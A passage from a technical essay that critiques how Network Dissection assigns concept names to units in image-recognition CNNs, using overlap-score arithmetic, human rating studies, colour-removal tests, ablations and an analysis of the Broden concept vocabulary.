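| conv3, Places | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| conv3, ImageNet and Places | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| conv5, Places | 0.08 | – | 0.03 | – | 0.03 | 0.01 | – | 0.13 |

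In the first layer, units for red, yellow, blue and purple pass the 0.04 cut-off, which shows that the method can recognise colour units. The best unit for white scores 0.03 and the only unit for black scores 0.02, both below the cut-off.

Each score also limits how common its colour can be, because the ceiling implies $s \le m/\mathrm{IoU}$. If a unit scores 0.11 for red, red can cover at most about 4.5% of the pixels. The limits are about 7% for yellow and 10% each for blue and purple. Allowing for rounding, these four colours together cover at most about 35% of the pixels, so the other seven must cover at least 65%, or more than 9% each on average. This is consistent with white, black, grey, brown and green being common enough for the ceiling to limit their scores, although we can't tell from the scores which of the seven are the most common.

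Brown and grey do not appear as names in the four lists, which cover 1,120 units. Yet "brown" was the best match for both the painting unit and the horse unit when Zhou and colleagues loosened the threshold. We would expect this pattern from a very common colour. In the first layer, however, the names may instead be missing because each unit computes a weighted sum of red, green and blue values, which is highest for extreme colours such as pure red or bright white. Grey and brown lie in the middle of the range, so a first-layer unit could hardly respond most strongly to them. Units in later layers combine many earlier ones and do not have this limitation.

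The first layer also has one unit named after an object. Unit 58 is named "sky", with a score of 0.06. Each of its values depends on a square of 11 by 11 pixels, about 0.2% of the image, which is too small to tell sky from a blue wall or a pale curtain. Its filter probably responds to smooth, light or bluish patches, which are most concentrated in sky. Another four units are named "ball pit", a type of scene, with scores of 0.02 or 0.03, too low to count as detectors. A ball pit is full of strongly coloured plastic balls, and a unit limited to such a small square can at most detect the colour or edge of one ball.

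Names in later layers are harder to judge because the units there take in enough of the image to detect more than a colour. In MIT CSAIL's lists, the third layer of the Places network has nine detectors named "grass", while the best unit for "green" scores 0.03. The same layer of a network trained on both ImageNet and Places has seven "grass" detectors and a best score of 0.02 for "green". Some of these "grass" units may respond to green in general, and others to the fine vertical texture of a lawn. The lists don't show which, because they give only the name and score of each unit's best match. Repeating the measurement on images without colour would be more informative.

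MIT CSAIL also lists the units in the fourth layer of an AlexNet after about 1,100 training steps. Of the 384 units, 166 are detectors, but for only 20 different concepts, and at least 19 are named "grass", with scores of 0.10 to 0.14. Zhou and colleagues found that object and part detectors begin to appear in the last convolutional layer after about 10,000 steps. It seems unlikely that so many units had learned to recognise grass so early, so they probably respond to something simpler, such as green or a fine texture. The scores do show that a good part of their activity lies on grass. With the areas in the invented example, a score of 0.14 would require about 61% of the unit mask to be on grass. The name may therefore describe where such a unit is active but not what it responds to.

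A unit's name can also switch between an object and a colour during training. MIT CSAIL lists unit 116 in the last convolutional layer of the Places network as "swimming pool" at one stage and "blue" at a later stage, with a score of 0.03 both times. The unit may have changed a little between the two measurements, but if its scores for "blue" and "swimming pool" are nearly equal, a very small change is enough to reverse their order.

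Zhou and colleagues describe a similar case in a network that they trained first on ImageNet and then on Places. One unit began by detecting white dogs and ended by detecting waterfalls, and at times in between its best match was "white" or "crystalline". During this retraining, 117 of the layer's 256 units changed their concept. The researchers judged the old and new concepts to be similar in colour for 18 of these units, in texture for 31 and in shape for 47. The retraining changed the network's weights, so the white-dog unit may really have learned to detect waterfalls. Or it may have responded to white throughout, and its name changed depending on which white things activated it most strongly.

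*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports that the later version of the method, which uses a larger unit mask, matched 8 of the 11 colours in VGG-16. The higher limit of 25% would make such matches easier. But the network, the images and the source of the object masks also changed, so the comparison with AlexNet does not isolate the effect of mask size.

### What the area penalty is good for

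Bau and colleagues treat a unit as a segmentation model, which is a reason to penalise large concepts. A segmentation model for green should mark all the green pixels, but the unit in the invented example marks only 6% of them. Its score of 0.0625 is therefore a fair measure of how well it segments green. The unit also marks only 10% of the grass, so its score for "grass" is not much better.

The penalty also helps to identify units that really respond to grass. Take a second unit with a mask of 500 pixels, 475 of them on grass and all of them green. This unit barely responds to green cars and curtains, so "grass" is the more informative name. A score that counted only the share of the mask on each concept would give 100% to "green" and 95% to "grass", and the unit would be named "green". IoU gives 0.0625 to "green" and 0.235 to "grass". Without some penalty for area, a broad concept would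 score at least as high on every unit as any narrower concept contained in it.

The weakness of this defence is that the unit could not have marked all the green pixels. The researchers set the threshold so that the mask contained 0.5% of the activations, and a mask of that size cannot cover a concept sixteen times as large. The low score for "green" therefore reflects their choice of threshold as much as the unit's behaviour. Both units get the same score for "green", although one responds to green things in general and the other almost only to lawns.

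Both units are named "grass", but their scores for it, 0.087 and 0.235, are quite different. Interpreting them requires the concept's area, which the published lists do not include. When grass covers 2% of the pixels, the highest possible score for "grass" is 0.25. The second unit comes close to that, while the first reaches about a third of it and gets the highest possible score for "green".

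## Tests of the labels: human ratings, colour removal and ablation

The arithmetic of the overlap score explains how a unit that responds to green can be named "grass", but not how often this happens in real networks. To find that out, researchers need evidence that doesn't come from the score. The most direct approach is to show people what activates a unit and let them judge the name.

### Votes on the names

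Zhou and colleagues ran this test on Amazon Mechanical Turk for the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on Places. For comparison, they reused the phrases that raters had written for the 2014 study. They kept the most common phrase for each unit, or the one given with the most confidence if the three raters disagreed. Raters then judged whether each phrase was valid, and Zhou and colleagues kept only the 882 units, out of 1,376, whose phrases passed.

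In the main test, a rater saw one phrase and fifteen images with the active patches highlighted, and voted yes or no on whether the phrase described most of the patches. Human-written phrases and names from Network Dissection came in random order, and the raters did not know which was which. Each cell below shows the percentage approval for the human-written phrases, then for the Network Dissection names, with the number of units in brackets.

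| Category | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 92 / 44 (36) | 80 / 53 (45) | 82 / 55 (44) | 84 / 42 (19) | 100 / 67 (12) |
| Object | 50 / 0 (2) | 68 / 59 (22) | 84 / 57 (109) | 83 / 65 (127) | 90 / 75 (114) |
| Texture | 68 / 26 (19) | 81 / 58 (53) | 83 / 42 (64) | 81 / 54 (72) | 96 / 39 (23) |
| Part | – | – | 92 / 85 (13) | 94 / 71 (17) | 88 / 75 (16) |
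| Material | – | 50 / 50 (2) | 100 / 50 (2) | 78 / 89 (9) | 100 / 75 (8) |
| Scene | – | 25 / 50 (4) | 67 / 53 (15) | 71 / 29 (14) | 81 / 86 (21) |
| All | 82 / 37 (57) | 76 / 56 (126) | 83 / 54 (247) | 82 / 59 (258) | 91 / 71 (194) |

Pooled over the five layers, approval of the automatic names was about 51% for colour units and 65% for object units. Approval of the human-written phrases was nearly the same for both kinds of unit, at about 85% and 84%.

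The comparison is somewhat unfair to Network Dissection because only the human-written phrases had already passed a vote. The raters also seem to have judged an automatic name for every unit, including units that don't count as detectors. In one of MIT CSAIL's lists for the third layer of an AlexNet, only 101 of the 384 units reach an IoU of 0.04, yet the raters voted on 247 units in that layer. Most of the names they saw there were probably matches too weak for Network Dissection to count.

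The researchers may have sorted the units into rows by the human-written phrase or by the automatic name, and their description of the study does not specify which. Whether the colour row is informative about colour units named after objects depends on this choice. Each unit appears in exactly one row, since the counts in every column add up to the total. Zhou and colleagues describe the counts as the number of units for each "type of description", which could refer to the phrases people wrote. But the six categories are those of Broden, and four units in the second layer are counted as scene units, although a unit there depends on a patch about 37 pixels wide. A person is unlikely to describe such a patch as a scene, whereas Network Dissection does give scene names such as "ball pit" to units in early layers. The automatic name therefore seems the more likely basis, although the evidence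 is weak.

The meaning of the colour row depends on how the researchers sorted the units. If they sorted by human-written phrase, the row contains units that people described as colours, and Network Dissection found an acceptable name for only about half of them, as we would expect if it often named colour units after objects. If they sorted by automatic name, the row contains units that Network Dissection named after colours, and about half of those names were poor. A green unit named "grass" would then be in the object row, so the colour row would give no evidence about it.

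The sample is also small. The last layer has only 12 colour units, so 67% approval means 8 of them, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 86%. Textures have the same gap as colours, at about 82% and 48%, even though the size ceiling is less severe for an average texture than for a common colour. Something other than concept size must explain at least part of the texture gap, and it could affect colours too.

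A larger vote of this kind would still miss the error in question. Suppose a unit responds to green and its fifteen strongest patches all happen to show lawns. A rater shown either "green" or "grass" should vote yes, because both words describe the patches. The raters never had to choose between two names. A table comparing the human-written phrases with the automatic names would be more useful, but Zhou and colleagues give only examples. In the fourth layer, Network Dissection named one unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", an error like naming the green unit "grass". It named another unit "chequered" where people had written "windows", so in that case the automatic name described a pattern and the human phrase named an object.

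### Removing the colour

Another way to identify a colour unit is to remove the colour from the images and see whether the unit's activation changes. This test needs no concept masks, so the area a colour covers has no direct effect on the result.

Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk, in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, ran this test on VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects, and found similar results for AlexNet. They used two sets of about 3,000 and 15,000 photographs, each in colour and in greyscale. The colour sensitivity of unit $j$ is the difference between its average activations:

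$$S_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} a_j^{(i)} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} a_j^{(i')}$$

Here $a_j^{(i)}$ is the unit's mean activation over the whole activation map for colour image $i$, $i'$ is the greyscale version of the same image, and $N$ is the number of images. A unit counts as colour-sensitive if the absolute value of $S_j$ exceeds two standard deviations of the values in its layer.

By this rule, about 7.1% of the units in every layer are colour-sensitive, with small variations. But the rule largely determines this figure. If the values in a layer were normally distributed around zero, 4.6% of them would lie more than two standard deviations from zero, however strongly the layer depended on colour. Doubling every unit's sensitivity would not change the share. The average sensitivity is more informative, and it falls in deeper layers.

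The averaging can also hide a colour unit. Suppose half the images are green and half are red, and a unit's activation is 6 for the green ones and 0 for the red ones. If its activation is 3 for all the greyscale versions, the average is 3 both times and the sensitivity is zero, even though the unit distinguishes green from red. Comparing each image with its own greyscale version would avoid this.

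To find out which colours a unit responds to, Engilberge and colleagues showed the network 100 images, each filled with a single fully saturated colour, with the hues evenly spaced around the colour wheel. Most of the colour-sensitive units had responses that peaked at one or two hues. One unit in the sixteenth and last convolutional layer responded only to yellow, and one in the first fully connected layer responded to both red and green. Some units did not respond to any of these images, presumably because they also need a shape or texture.

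The researchers then checked whether each unit preferred particular kinds of object. For every object class, they added up the unit's activation over the images with that class and converted the totals into shares. They summarised these as a skewness value, which is 0 if all the shares are equal and 1 if the unit is active for only one class. The yellow unit had a skewness of 0.22, and the images that activated it most strongly all showed yellow buses. Most of their other example units had values around 0.12, and each responded to the same colour on many kinds of object.

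Together, these measurements could show what different units named "grass" by Network Dissection detect. A unit that detects green should respond to a plain green image and to green cars, and its activation for a lawn should fall when the lawn turns grey. A unit that detects the texture of grass should remain active on the grey lawn. A unit that needs both the colour and the texture would respond to neither the plain green image nor the grey lawn, so "grass" may be a good name for it.

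Removing colour from an image disrupts every layer of the network, so the response of a unit deep in the network may change because its inputs have changed, even if the unit doesn't respond to any particular colour. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) tested VGG-M, another network trained on ImageNet, on a set of photographs with and without colour. Removing the colour raised the share of photographs for which the network's top prediction was wrong from 27.5% to 51.1%.

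Rafegas and colleagues measured colour selectivity without altering the images. For each unit, they took up to 100 image patches that activated it to at least 70% of its maximum and averaged them, giving more weight to patches with higher activation. The average has the patches' colour if they share one and is greyish otherwise. They then found the direction in colour space along which the average's pixels vary most and measured its angle to the black-to-white axis. They divided this angle by 90 degrees to get an index from 0, where the pixels differ mainly in brightness, to 1, where they differ mainly in colour.

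They also defined a class selectivity index,

$$\gamma = \frac{N - M}{N - 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of patches and $M$ is the smallest number of classes that together account for a chosen share of the unit's activation. With 100 patches, a unit that needs only one class scores 1, and a unit that needs 34 classes scores 0.67. A unit can score highly on both indices, as does one in the fourth layer that responds to red mushrooms.

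Rafegas and colleagues estimate that 40% of units in the shallow layers are colour-selective, and conclude that colour plays a role at every level of the network. In the rating study, the colour row contains a similar share of AlexNet's first layer (36 of 96 units, or 38%), but only 12 of the 256 units in the last layer, or 5%. The share is lower still among detectors. One of MIT CSAIL's lists, for a layer of 256 units, includes only one colour detector. These figures are only roughly comparable because the networks and training images differ.

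Network Dissection gives each unit only one name, so a low share of colour names in later layers is not necessarily an error. The unit for red mushrooms would be named either "red" or after an object, and with an object name it would be left out of the colour count. The colour indices count it as a colour unit regardless of what else it responds to.

Zhou and colleagues also dissected an AlexNet trained to predict the colours of greyscale photographs. It had never received colour as an input, and almost none of its units got colour names. This is reassuring, because such a network might well have units that are active on foliage or sky, which could have matched "green" or "blue" by association. But the researchers compared the networks at the fifth convolutional layer, where colour names are rare anyway and the size ceiling keeps the scores for common colours low. The result suggests that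 Network Dissection rarely gives colour names to units that receive no colour information, but it doesn't show how often real colour units get other names.

### Whether "object detectors" detect objects

A unit that responds to an object may still be a poor guide to whether the object is present. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that this is true of the units earlier researchers called object detectors. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers.

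One of these units, in the first fully connected layer, looks like a detector for Monarch butterflies when judged only by its strongest activations. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most strongly, 59 show Monarchs, a precision of 98%. The 2014 study of AlexNet units, which used raters instead of class labels, counted a unit as a detector if its precision was above 75%. But the collection contains 1,241 photographs of Monarchs, so the top 60 includes only about 5% of them, and 72 of them do not activate the unit at all. A lower activation threshold includes far more of the Monarch photographs, but by the researchers' count over 99% of the photographs above that threshold show something else.

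That last figure depends heavily on how rare Monarchs are, since they make up only 0.17% of the photographs. If a unit exceeded its threshold on every Monarch and on 10% of the other photographs, that 10% would be about 72,000 photographs, and 98% of the photographs above the threshold would show something other than a Monarch. A unit can therefore separate a rare class quite well and still produce mostly false alarms.

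Gale and colleagues chose the lower threshold by maximising informedness, which is the share of the class above the threshold minus the share of everything else above it. The Monarch unit reaches 0.82, which is a balanced accuracy of 91%, since balanced accuracy is (informedness + 1) / 2. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports a balanced accuracy of 85.6% for its airplane unit and presents this as evidence that the unit detects airplanes. By this measure the Monarch unit, which Gale and colleagues reject as a detector, is the better of the two. Much of the dispute is about how reliable a unit must be to be called a "detector", and Gale and colleagues accept that this is partly a question of terminology.

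Their results for units named using Network Dissection are more troubling. They tested all the units named "bus" in one layer of each of three networks, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed a bus. The table gives the share of bus photographs among the 100 that activated each unit most strongly.

| Network and training images | Units named "bus" | Range of IoU | Lowest share of buses | Highest share of buses |
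|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Places | 7 | 0.04–0.15 | 8% | 53% |
| GoogLeNet, Places | 17 | 0.04–0.17 | 0% | 41% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 25 | 0.04–0.11 | 0% | 58% |

In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, eight of the 25 units had no bus among their top 100 photographs, including the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" in that layer. Each of the 49 units was more active on average for photographs of buses than for other photographs, so the name has some basis. But many of these units respond more strongly to something else.

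Some of the mismatch may come from differences between the image collections. Broden includes many street scenes, where a unit that responds to large boxy vehicles or rows of windows would often be active on buses. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the same unit might respond more strongly to other vehicles and buildings there. Each ImageNet photograph also has only one label, so a bus in the background of a photograph labelled as something else would count as a mistake. These differences would explain the low shares even if the overlap scores were right, but they would also make the name "bus" dependent on the image collection.

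Gale and colleagues also showed volunteers artificial images that a program had generated to activate each unit as strongly as possible. In the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, at least 80% of the volunteers saw a common object in the images for only 4.3% of the 256 units. In the rating study, 45% of the units in the same layer of the Places network (114 of 256) were object units. The two figures measure different things, because Gale's volunteers had to answer no if they saw only a shared colour, shape or texture, and the generated images looked less natural than photographs. Still, how interpretable a layer seems depends a great deal on what people are shown.

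### The 0.04 cut-off and the rotation test

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben objects to Network Dissection on similar grounds. He criticises the low cut-off of 0.04 and points out that even the best examples in the original paper reach an IoU of only about 0.3. ResNet has the largest number of unique detectors of the networks in that paper, yet most of its units fall below the cut-off. Only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit, while as many as 37 units match "airplane". He holds that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or changing the unit alters the concept's role in the network's predictions. Overlap scores address only the first condition.

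Whether 0.04 is too low depends partly on what a unit could score by chance. Suppose the unit mask covers a share $m$ of all pixels and the concept a share $s$, and the unit is active at random locations. On average the masks then share $ms$ of the pixels, and the expected IoU is roughly

$$\frac{ms}{m + s - ms} < m$$

When a unit's mask covers 0.5% of pixels, the score expected from chance is always below 0.005, so a score of 0.04 is at least eight times as high. This supports the cut-off as evidence of some association between the unit and the concept, but doesn't show how reliable the label is. The margin is smaller in practice because real unit masks consist of connected patches and Network Dissection picks the best of about 1,200 concepts, so some accidental matches will score well above the average.

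The rotation test gives a more realistic baseline because random mixtures of AlexNet's units produce masks from the same kinds of activation map as the units themselves. The mixtures had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original units, and the more completely Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer, the fewer unique detectors remained. The rotation did not harm scene classification. After the researchers retrained the later layers, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotated units and 51.9% with the original ones.

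The same loose cut-off applied to the original units and the mixtures, but the mixtures had only about a fifth as many unique detectors, so the names are not only a product of the method. Some mixtures still scored above 0.04, which shows that a match can occur without any special link between a concept and a single unit. In one set of examples, for heads, the image patches that most strongly activated a mixture looked as consistent as those of a single unit, but the mixture's IoU over the whole collection was lower. Raters who see only the top patches would miss this difference.

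Rotation does not reduce the number of interpretable units in every architecture. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the test on three networks trained on ImageNet. Rotation again reduced the number in a standard ResNet-50. The number stayed the same in a ResNet-50 without the step that replaces negative values with zero at the output of each block, and it increased in ConvNeXt, a newer network that also lacks this step at its block outputs. The last two networks had far fewer interpretable units than the standard ResNet-50 before rotation.

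Godfrey and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Replacing negative values with zero acts on each unit separately, so it matters which values belong to which unit. We can reorder the units or multiply them by positive numbers before this step and undo the change afterwards, but we generally can't undo mixing them. Without the step, the network's design does less to favour single units over mixtures. Names for single units are therefore better supported in layers where this step occurs, as it does in AlexNet and VGG-16.

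Even there, the rotation test compares single units with mixtures, not one name with another. If a unit named "grass" actually responds to green, mixing it with 255 other units would destroy its match with grass just as it would destroy a correct match.

### Switching units off

Freiesleben's second condition requires an intervention. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau and his co-authors set units of VGG-16 to zero and, without retraining the network, measured how well it still recognised each type of scene. They first removed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer on its own and ranked the units by how much accuracy the network lost on the training images. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on new images.

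For ski resorts, the test was to tell them apart from all other scenes, with an accuracy of 50% for guessing.

| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scene classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four units most important for recognising ski resorts match snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 reduces the network's accuracy on ski resorts almost to chance but hardly affects its overall accuracy. The same pattern holds for the other classes. When the researchers removed the 20 most important units for each class in turn, accuracy for that class fell to 53.0% on average.

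This is strong evidence that the network depends on a small number of units for each class. Freiesleben had drawn a more sceptical conclusion from a 2018 ablation study by Zhou, Sun, Bau and Torralba, where he puts the average loss for a class at around 8%. Removing 20 units at once has a much larger effect, although it is weaker evidence about any single unit. It also doesn't quite meet his condition, because none of the removed units is named after ski resorts. To test the name "snow", we would have to check whether the network loses its ability to deal with snow.

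A unit can be important while its name is wrong. Suppose the unit named "snow" responds to anything large and white. Removing it would reduce the accuracy for ski resorts whether the unit responds to snow or to white, because ski resorts are full of snow. To tell which it responds to, we would need scenes that have only one of the two, such as a white-tiled bathroom or a ski slope tinted orange by the sunset. The researchers also found that units which are important for many classes tend to have higher IoU scores, but a unit for white might be useful for many classes as well. A unit could also have an accurate name and play no part in the network's decisions.

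An ablation tests a name more directly if the researchers choose the units by name and then measure the effect on the named thing. The same paper does this for a network that generates pictures of churches. The researchers removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree", and the area covered by trees fell by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. Buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. If the units had represented green in general, we would expect lawns and other green things to change too. Switching on the 20 units that best matched "door" added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or sky.

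These experiments support the names much better than the ski-resort result does, though they test units in groups of 20. They also work only for a generator, where a unit helps produce the picture. A classifier takes the picture as input, so removing a unit affects only the network's answer.

### Units that respond to what is missing

All these names describe something that is present where the unit is active. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a unit's activation can also depend on what is absent. By its definition, a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. This requires only a negative weight from an earlier unit that responds to the concept, plus some other input that keeps the unit active when the concept is missing.

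In one of their examples, they trained a small network to decide whether an image contained a green pixel, using images that also had 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight for red and blue pixels and a negative one for green. The patches that activate this output most strongly contain only red or blue pixels, so anyone who named it after those patches would miss green, the colour that matters. Engilberge and colleagues had found a similar unit in VGG-19, which responded to almost every hue except one.

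Hesse and colleagues tested whether this happens in ordinary networks. They took the 100 images that most strongly activated each unit of a network's final layer and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The table gives the average activation for three networks trained on ImageNet.

| Patch pasted into the image | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
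| Random patch | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Patch that activates the unit most | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| Patch that activates the unit least | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

In VGG-19, a random patch reduces the activation by 10%. The least activating patch reduces it by 68% in VGG-19 and 83% in ResNet-50, even though it covers only a corner of the image. The suppressing patches often show something closely related to what the unit responds to. For instance, one unit that is important for recognising Border Collies is suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed.

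An overlap score cannot detect that a concept suppresses a unit. The unit mask is empty where the concept appears, so the two masks share no pixels and the IoU is 0. A concept that has no effect on the unit can also score 0, if the unit is active only elsewhere. The two cases differ in the unit's negative values, which many networks replace with zero before the activation map is recorded.

Compositional explanations label each unit with the combination of concepts, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that has the highest IoU. Hesse and colleagues tested the NOT terms by pasting patches of those concepts into images. The average activation was almost the same as with random patches in the same units, at 2.51 against 2.53 in VGG-19 and 0.15 for both in ResNet-50. In these labels, NOT means only that the unit mask and the concept mask rarely overlap.

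## How a fixed list of concepts decides the name

Network Dissection can only name a unit from a vocabulary that people fixed before examining any units. The vocabulary has no entry for "none of these", so if the concept a unit responds to is missing, the unit gets the name of the listed concept with the highest overlap score. If that score is 0.04 or lower, the unit gets no name.

Bau and colleagues warn that a unit will not score well if its concept is absent from Broden. But a missing concept often overlaps with a listed one, as whiskers do with cats, so the unit may still pass the cut-off and count as a detector for the listed concept. In a list of results, it looks the same as a correctly named unit.

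### The nearest name on the list

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, has many units that detect shapes for which Broden has no category. Researchers who sorted the 1,056 units of its first five layers by hand found units for edges, lines, curves, corners, small circles and the boundaries between objects. Line units make up about a quarter of the third layer.

In the fifth layer, many units look like detectors of curves, boundaries or eyes, but Network Dissection matches them weakly with something else, often an object that a unit so early in the network is unlikely to detect. For example, unit 372 matches "cat" best, although it appears to respond to whiskers that point left. Some of the hand-made names may be wrong too, because people chose them by looking at the images that activate each unit and spent only a few minutes on many of the units.

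Colour units have a similar problem, because Broden's colour names describe single pixels. A colour-contrast unit responds where one colour meets another, such as blue next to yellow, and neither colour's name describes the transition. InceptionV1 also has units that respond to the absence of colour. Broden divides black-and-white images among "black", "grey" and "white", so each name can cover only part of what such a unit responds to.

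Bau and colleagues acknowledge that Broden's colours and textures provide good names for only a minority of the units in the first layer of AlexNet.

A unit can get a poor name even when the list contains a better one. Network Dissection gave the name "crosswalk" to the unit that people called "horizontal lines", although Broden includes the textures "striped" and "banded", which are closer to the human phrase. These textures may have scored lower because the program scores textures only on texture photographs, where stripes run in many directions and a unit for horizontal lines would match only some of them.

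The unit that overlap scoring named "chequered" and people called "windows" is a clearer case. Broden's sources include the object "windowpane", so a suitable word was available but got a lower score. Zhou and colleagues regard such pairs as different descriptions of the same concept, which may be fair, since a grid of windows is chequered. We could test which name is better by showing the unit a chequered tablecloth and a building with round windows.

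### What Broden's merging rules change

Broden's sources sometimes have different words for the same thing, such as "autobus" in ADE and "bus" in Pascal. Merging synonyms gives a unit that detects buses one concept mask to match. Suppose each source has 400 pixels of buses, and the unit is active on 100 of them in each source and nowhere else. With a merged label, its IoU is 200/800, or 0.25. With separate labels, its IoU for "bus" is 100/500, or 0.20, because its activity on the other source's buses counts as a mistake. Separate labels could also add two to a layer's count of unique detectors when the layer has learned only one concept.

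Merging labels can also group things that a unit responds to differently. Broden uses one "leg" label and one "head" label for all animals. Suppose cats cover 2,000 pixels, heads of all kinds cover 3,000, and cats' heads cover 500. Suppose also that a unit is active on 250 pixels, all on cats' heads.

| Concept | On Broden's list? | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| cat | yes | 250/2,000 = 0.125 |
| head | yes | 250/3,000 = 0.083 |
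| cat's head | no | 250/500 = 0.50 |

The unit gets the name "cat" with a modest score, although it marks half of all the cats' heads without error. A reader of the results would think it was a mediocre cat detector.

Every class in Broden corresponds to an English word, and some words have several meanings. If the sources used "trunk" for trees, cars and elephants, one mask could cover all three. Bau and colleagues excluded a few synonyms as too general, but this solves only part of the problem.

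Ignoring positions such as "left" and "top" makes a concept larger and gives it more examples, which is useful if a unit responds to legs on either side. But many units in early layers respond to only one orientation. A unit for edges that curve left and another for edges that curve right may well get the same name, and they would then count as one unique detector.

The rule that a concept must appear in at least ten images removes rare things from the list. It is also less generous than it looks. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, count 29,836 images in the two parts of Broden that have object labels. With a unit mask of 0.5%, an object must cover at least 0.02% of the pixels to reach an IoU of 0.04, because of the size ceiling. In this collection, 0.02% is about as many pixels as six whole images contain. An object that appears in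 exactly ten images would therefore have to fill about 60% of each one. Many objects near the minimum are on the list but can hardly ever become a unit's name. (This assumes that the images have equal sizes and that the unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels in them.)

### More names, more chances

Broden has 584 objects and 11 colours. A category with more names has more chances to produce the highest score, especially for a unit whose real concept is missing. Suppose each listed concept has a 0.1% chance of passing the cut-off by accident, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of $n$ concepts passes is

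$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

If each concept independently has a 0.1% chance of matching a unit by accident, the chance of at least one accidental match is 44% for the objects, 21% for the 234 parts, 4.6% for the 47 textures and 1.1% for the colours. A unit is then about 40 times as likely to match an object by accident as a colour.

In practice the chances differ between concepts and depend on one another. "Bed" and "bedclothes" cover many of the same pixels, so together they give less than two separate chances. Other differences between the categories can also outweigh the calculated advantage of having more names. In the MIT CSAIL list with 99 detectors, texture names far outnumber scene names, although Broden has ten times as many scenes as textures.

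Differences in the number of concepts per category also distort the count of unique detectors, even if every unit has the right name. Because the list has only 11 colours, 100 colour units can add at most 11 to the count, while 100 object units could add 100.

A longer list of concepts can also increase the number of detectors. If the existing masks and image sets stay the same, adding a concept can raise a unit's best score but can't lower it. The number of detectors therefore can't fall, and counts from vocabularies of different lengths aren't directly comparable. The number of unique detectors can rise or fall. For example, adding "animal" might give one name to three units that previously counted as "dog", "cat" and "horse" detectors.

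### The list from 2020

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* used a different vocabulary, with 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours. These add up to 1,823, though the paper also gives a total of 1,825. This vocabulary leaves out scenes and textures, so a unit that responds to stripes can't be given a texture name.

Most of the parts are halves of objects rather than parts in the ordinary sense. The researchers divided each of the 335 objects into a top, bottom, left and right half, based on the rectangle that encloses it. These 1,340 halves make up 92% of all the parts, leaving only 112 others. They restore, in a simple form, the position information that the merging rules removed in 2017. A unit for the upper half of a bus can now have its own name, but a unit for curves that bend to the left still cannot, unless those curves happen to lie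 on the left half of some object.

The table shows how many concepts matched at least one unit in two layers of VGG-16, and what share of each category this represents.

| Category | Concepts on the list | Matched in conv5_3 | Share of category | Matched in conv5_1 | Share of category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 335 | 51 | 15% | 28 | 8% |
| Part | 1,452 | 22 | 1.5% | 25 | 1.7% |
| Material | 25 | 12 | 48% | 9 | 36% |
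| Colour | 11 | 8 | 73% | 8 | 73% |

The paper describes conv5_3, the last convolutional layer, as having many object classes and relatively few parts and materials. That is right by number, since objects make up 51 of the 93 matched concepts and colours only 8. But the order is almost reversed when measured by the share of each category that is matched, which is nearly three quarters for colours, half for materials and less than one in six for objects.

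The low share for parts depends on the halves. If all 22 matched parts were ordinary ones, 20% of the 112 ordinary parts would have matched, a higher share than for objects. If all 22 were halves, 1.6% of the halves would have matched.

The shares can mislead as well, because a short list fills up quickly. If $u$ units get their names at random from a category with $n$ concepts, the expected number of different names is

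$$n\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{u}\right)$$

By this formula, 14 colour units would produce about 8 different colour names and 28 units about 10. For objects, 55 units would produce about 51 names and 110 units about 94. Doubling the number of units nearly doubles the number of object names but adds only about two colours. A match for 73% of the colours could therefore come from a small or a large fraction of the layer's 512 units. We need the number of units in each category, as well as the number of different names, to judge how much of a layer is devoted to colour.

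Colour masks also have no errors, and material masks have fewer than object or part masks. The categories with the highest shares have both the shortest lists and the most accurate masks, so we can't tell from the counts alone how much of those shares comes from these two influences and how much from what the network has learned.

### Naming the same units with different images

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the names depend on the labelled collection, which they call the probe dataset. They took a ResNet18 trained to classify scenes and named its units twice, once with the 19,733 images from ADE and once with the 10,103 images from Pascal. Both sets are part of Broden and have labels for objects and parts. Because the network stayed the same, any change in a name had to come from the probe dataset.

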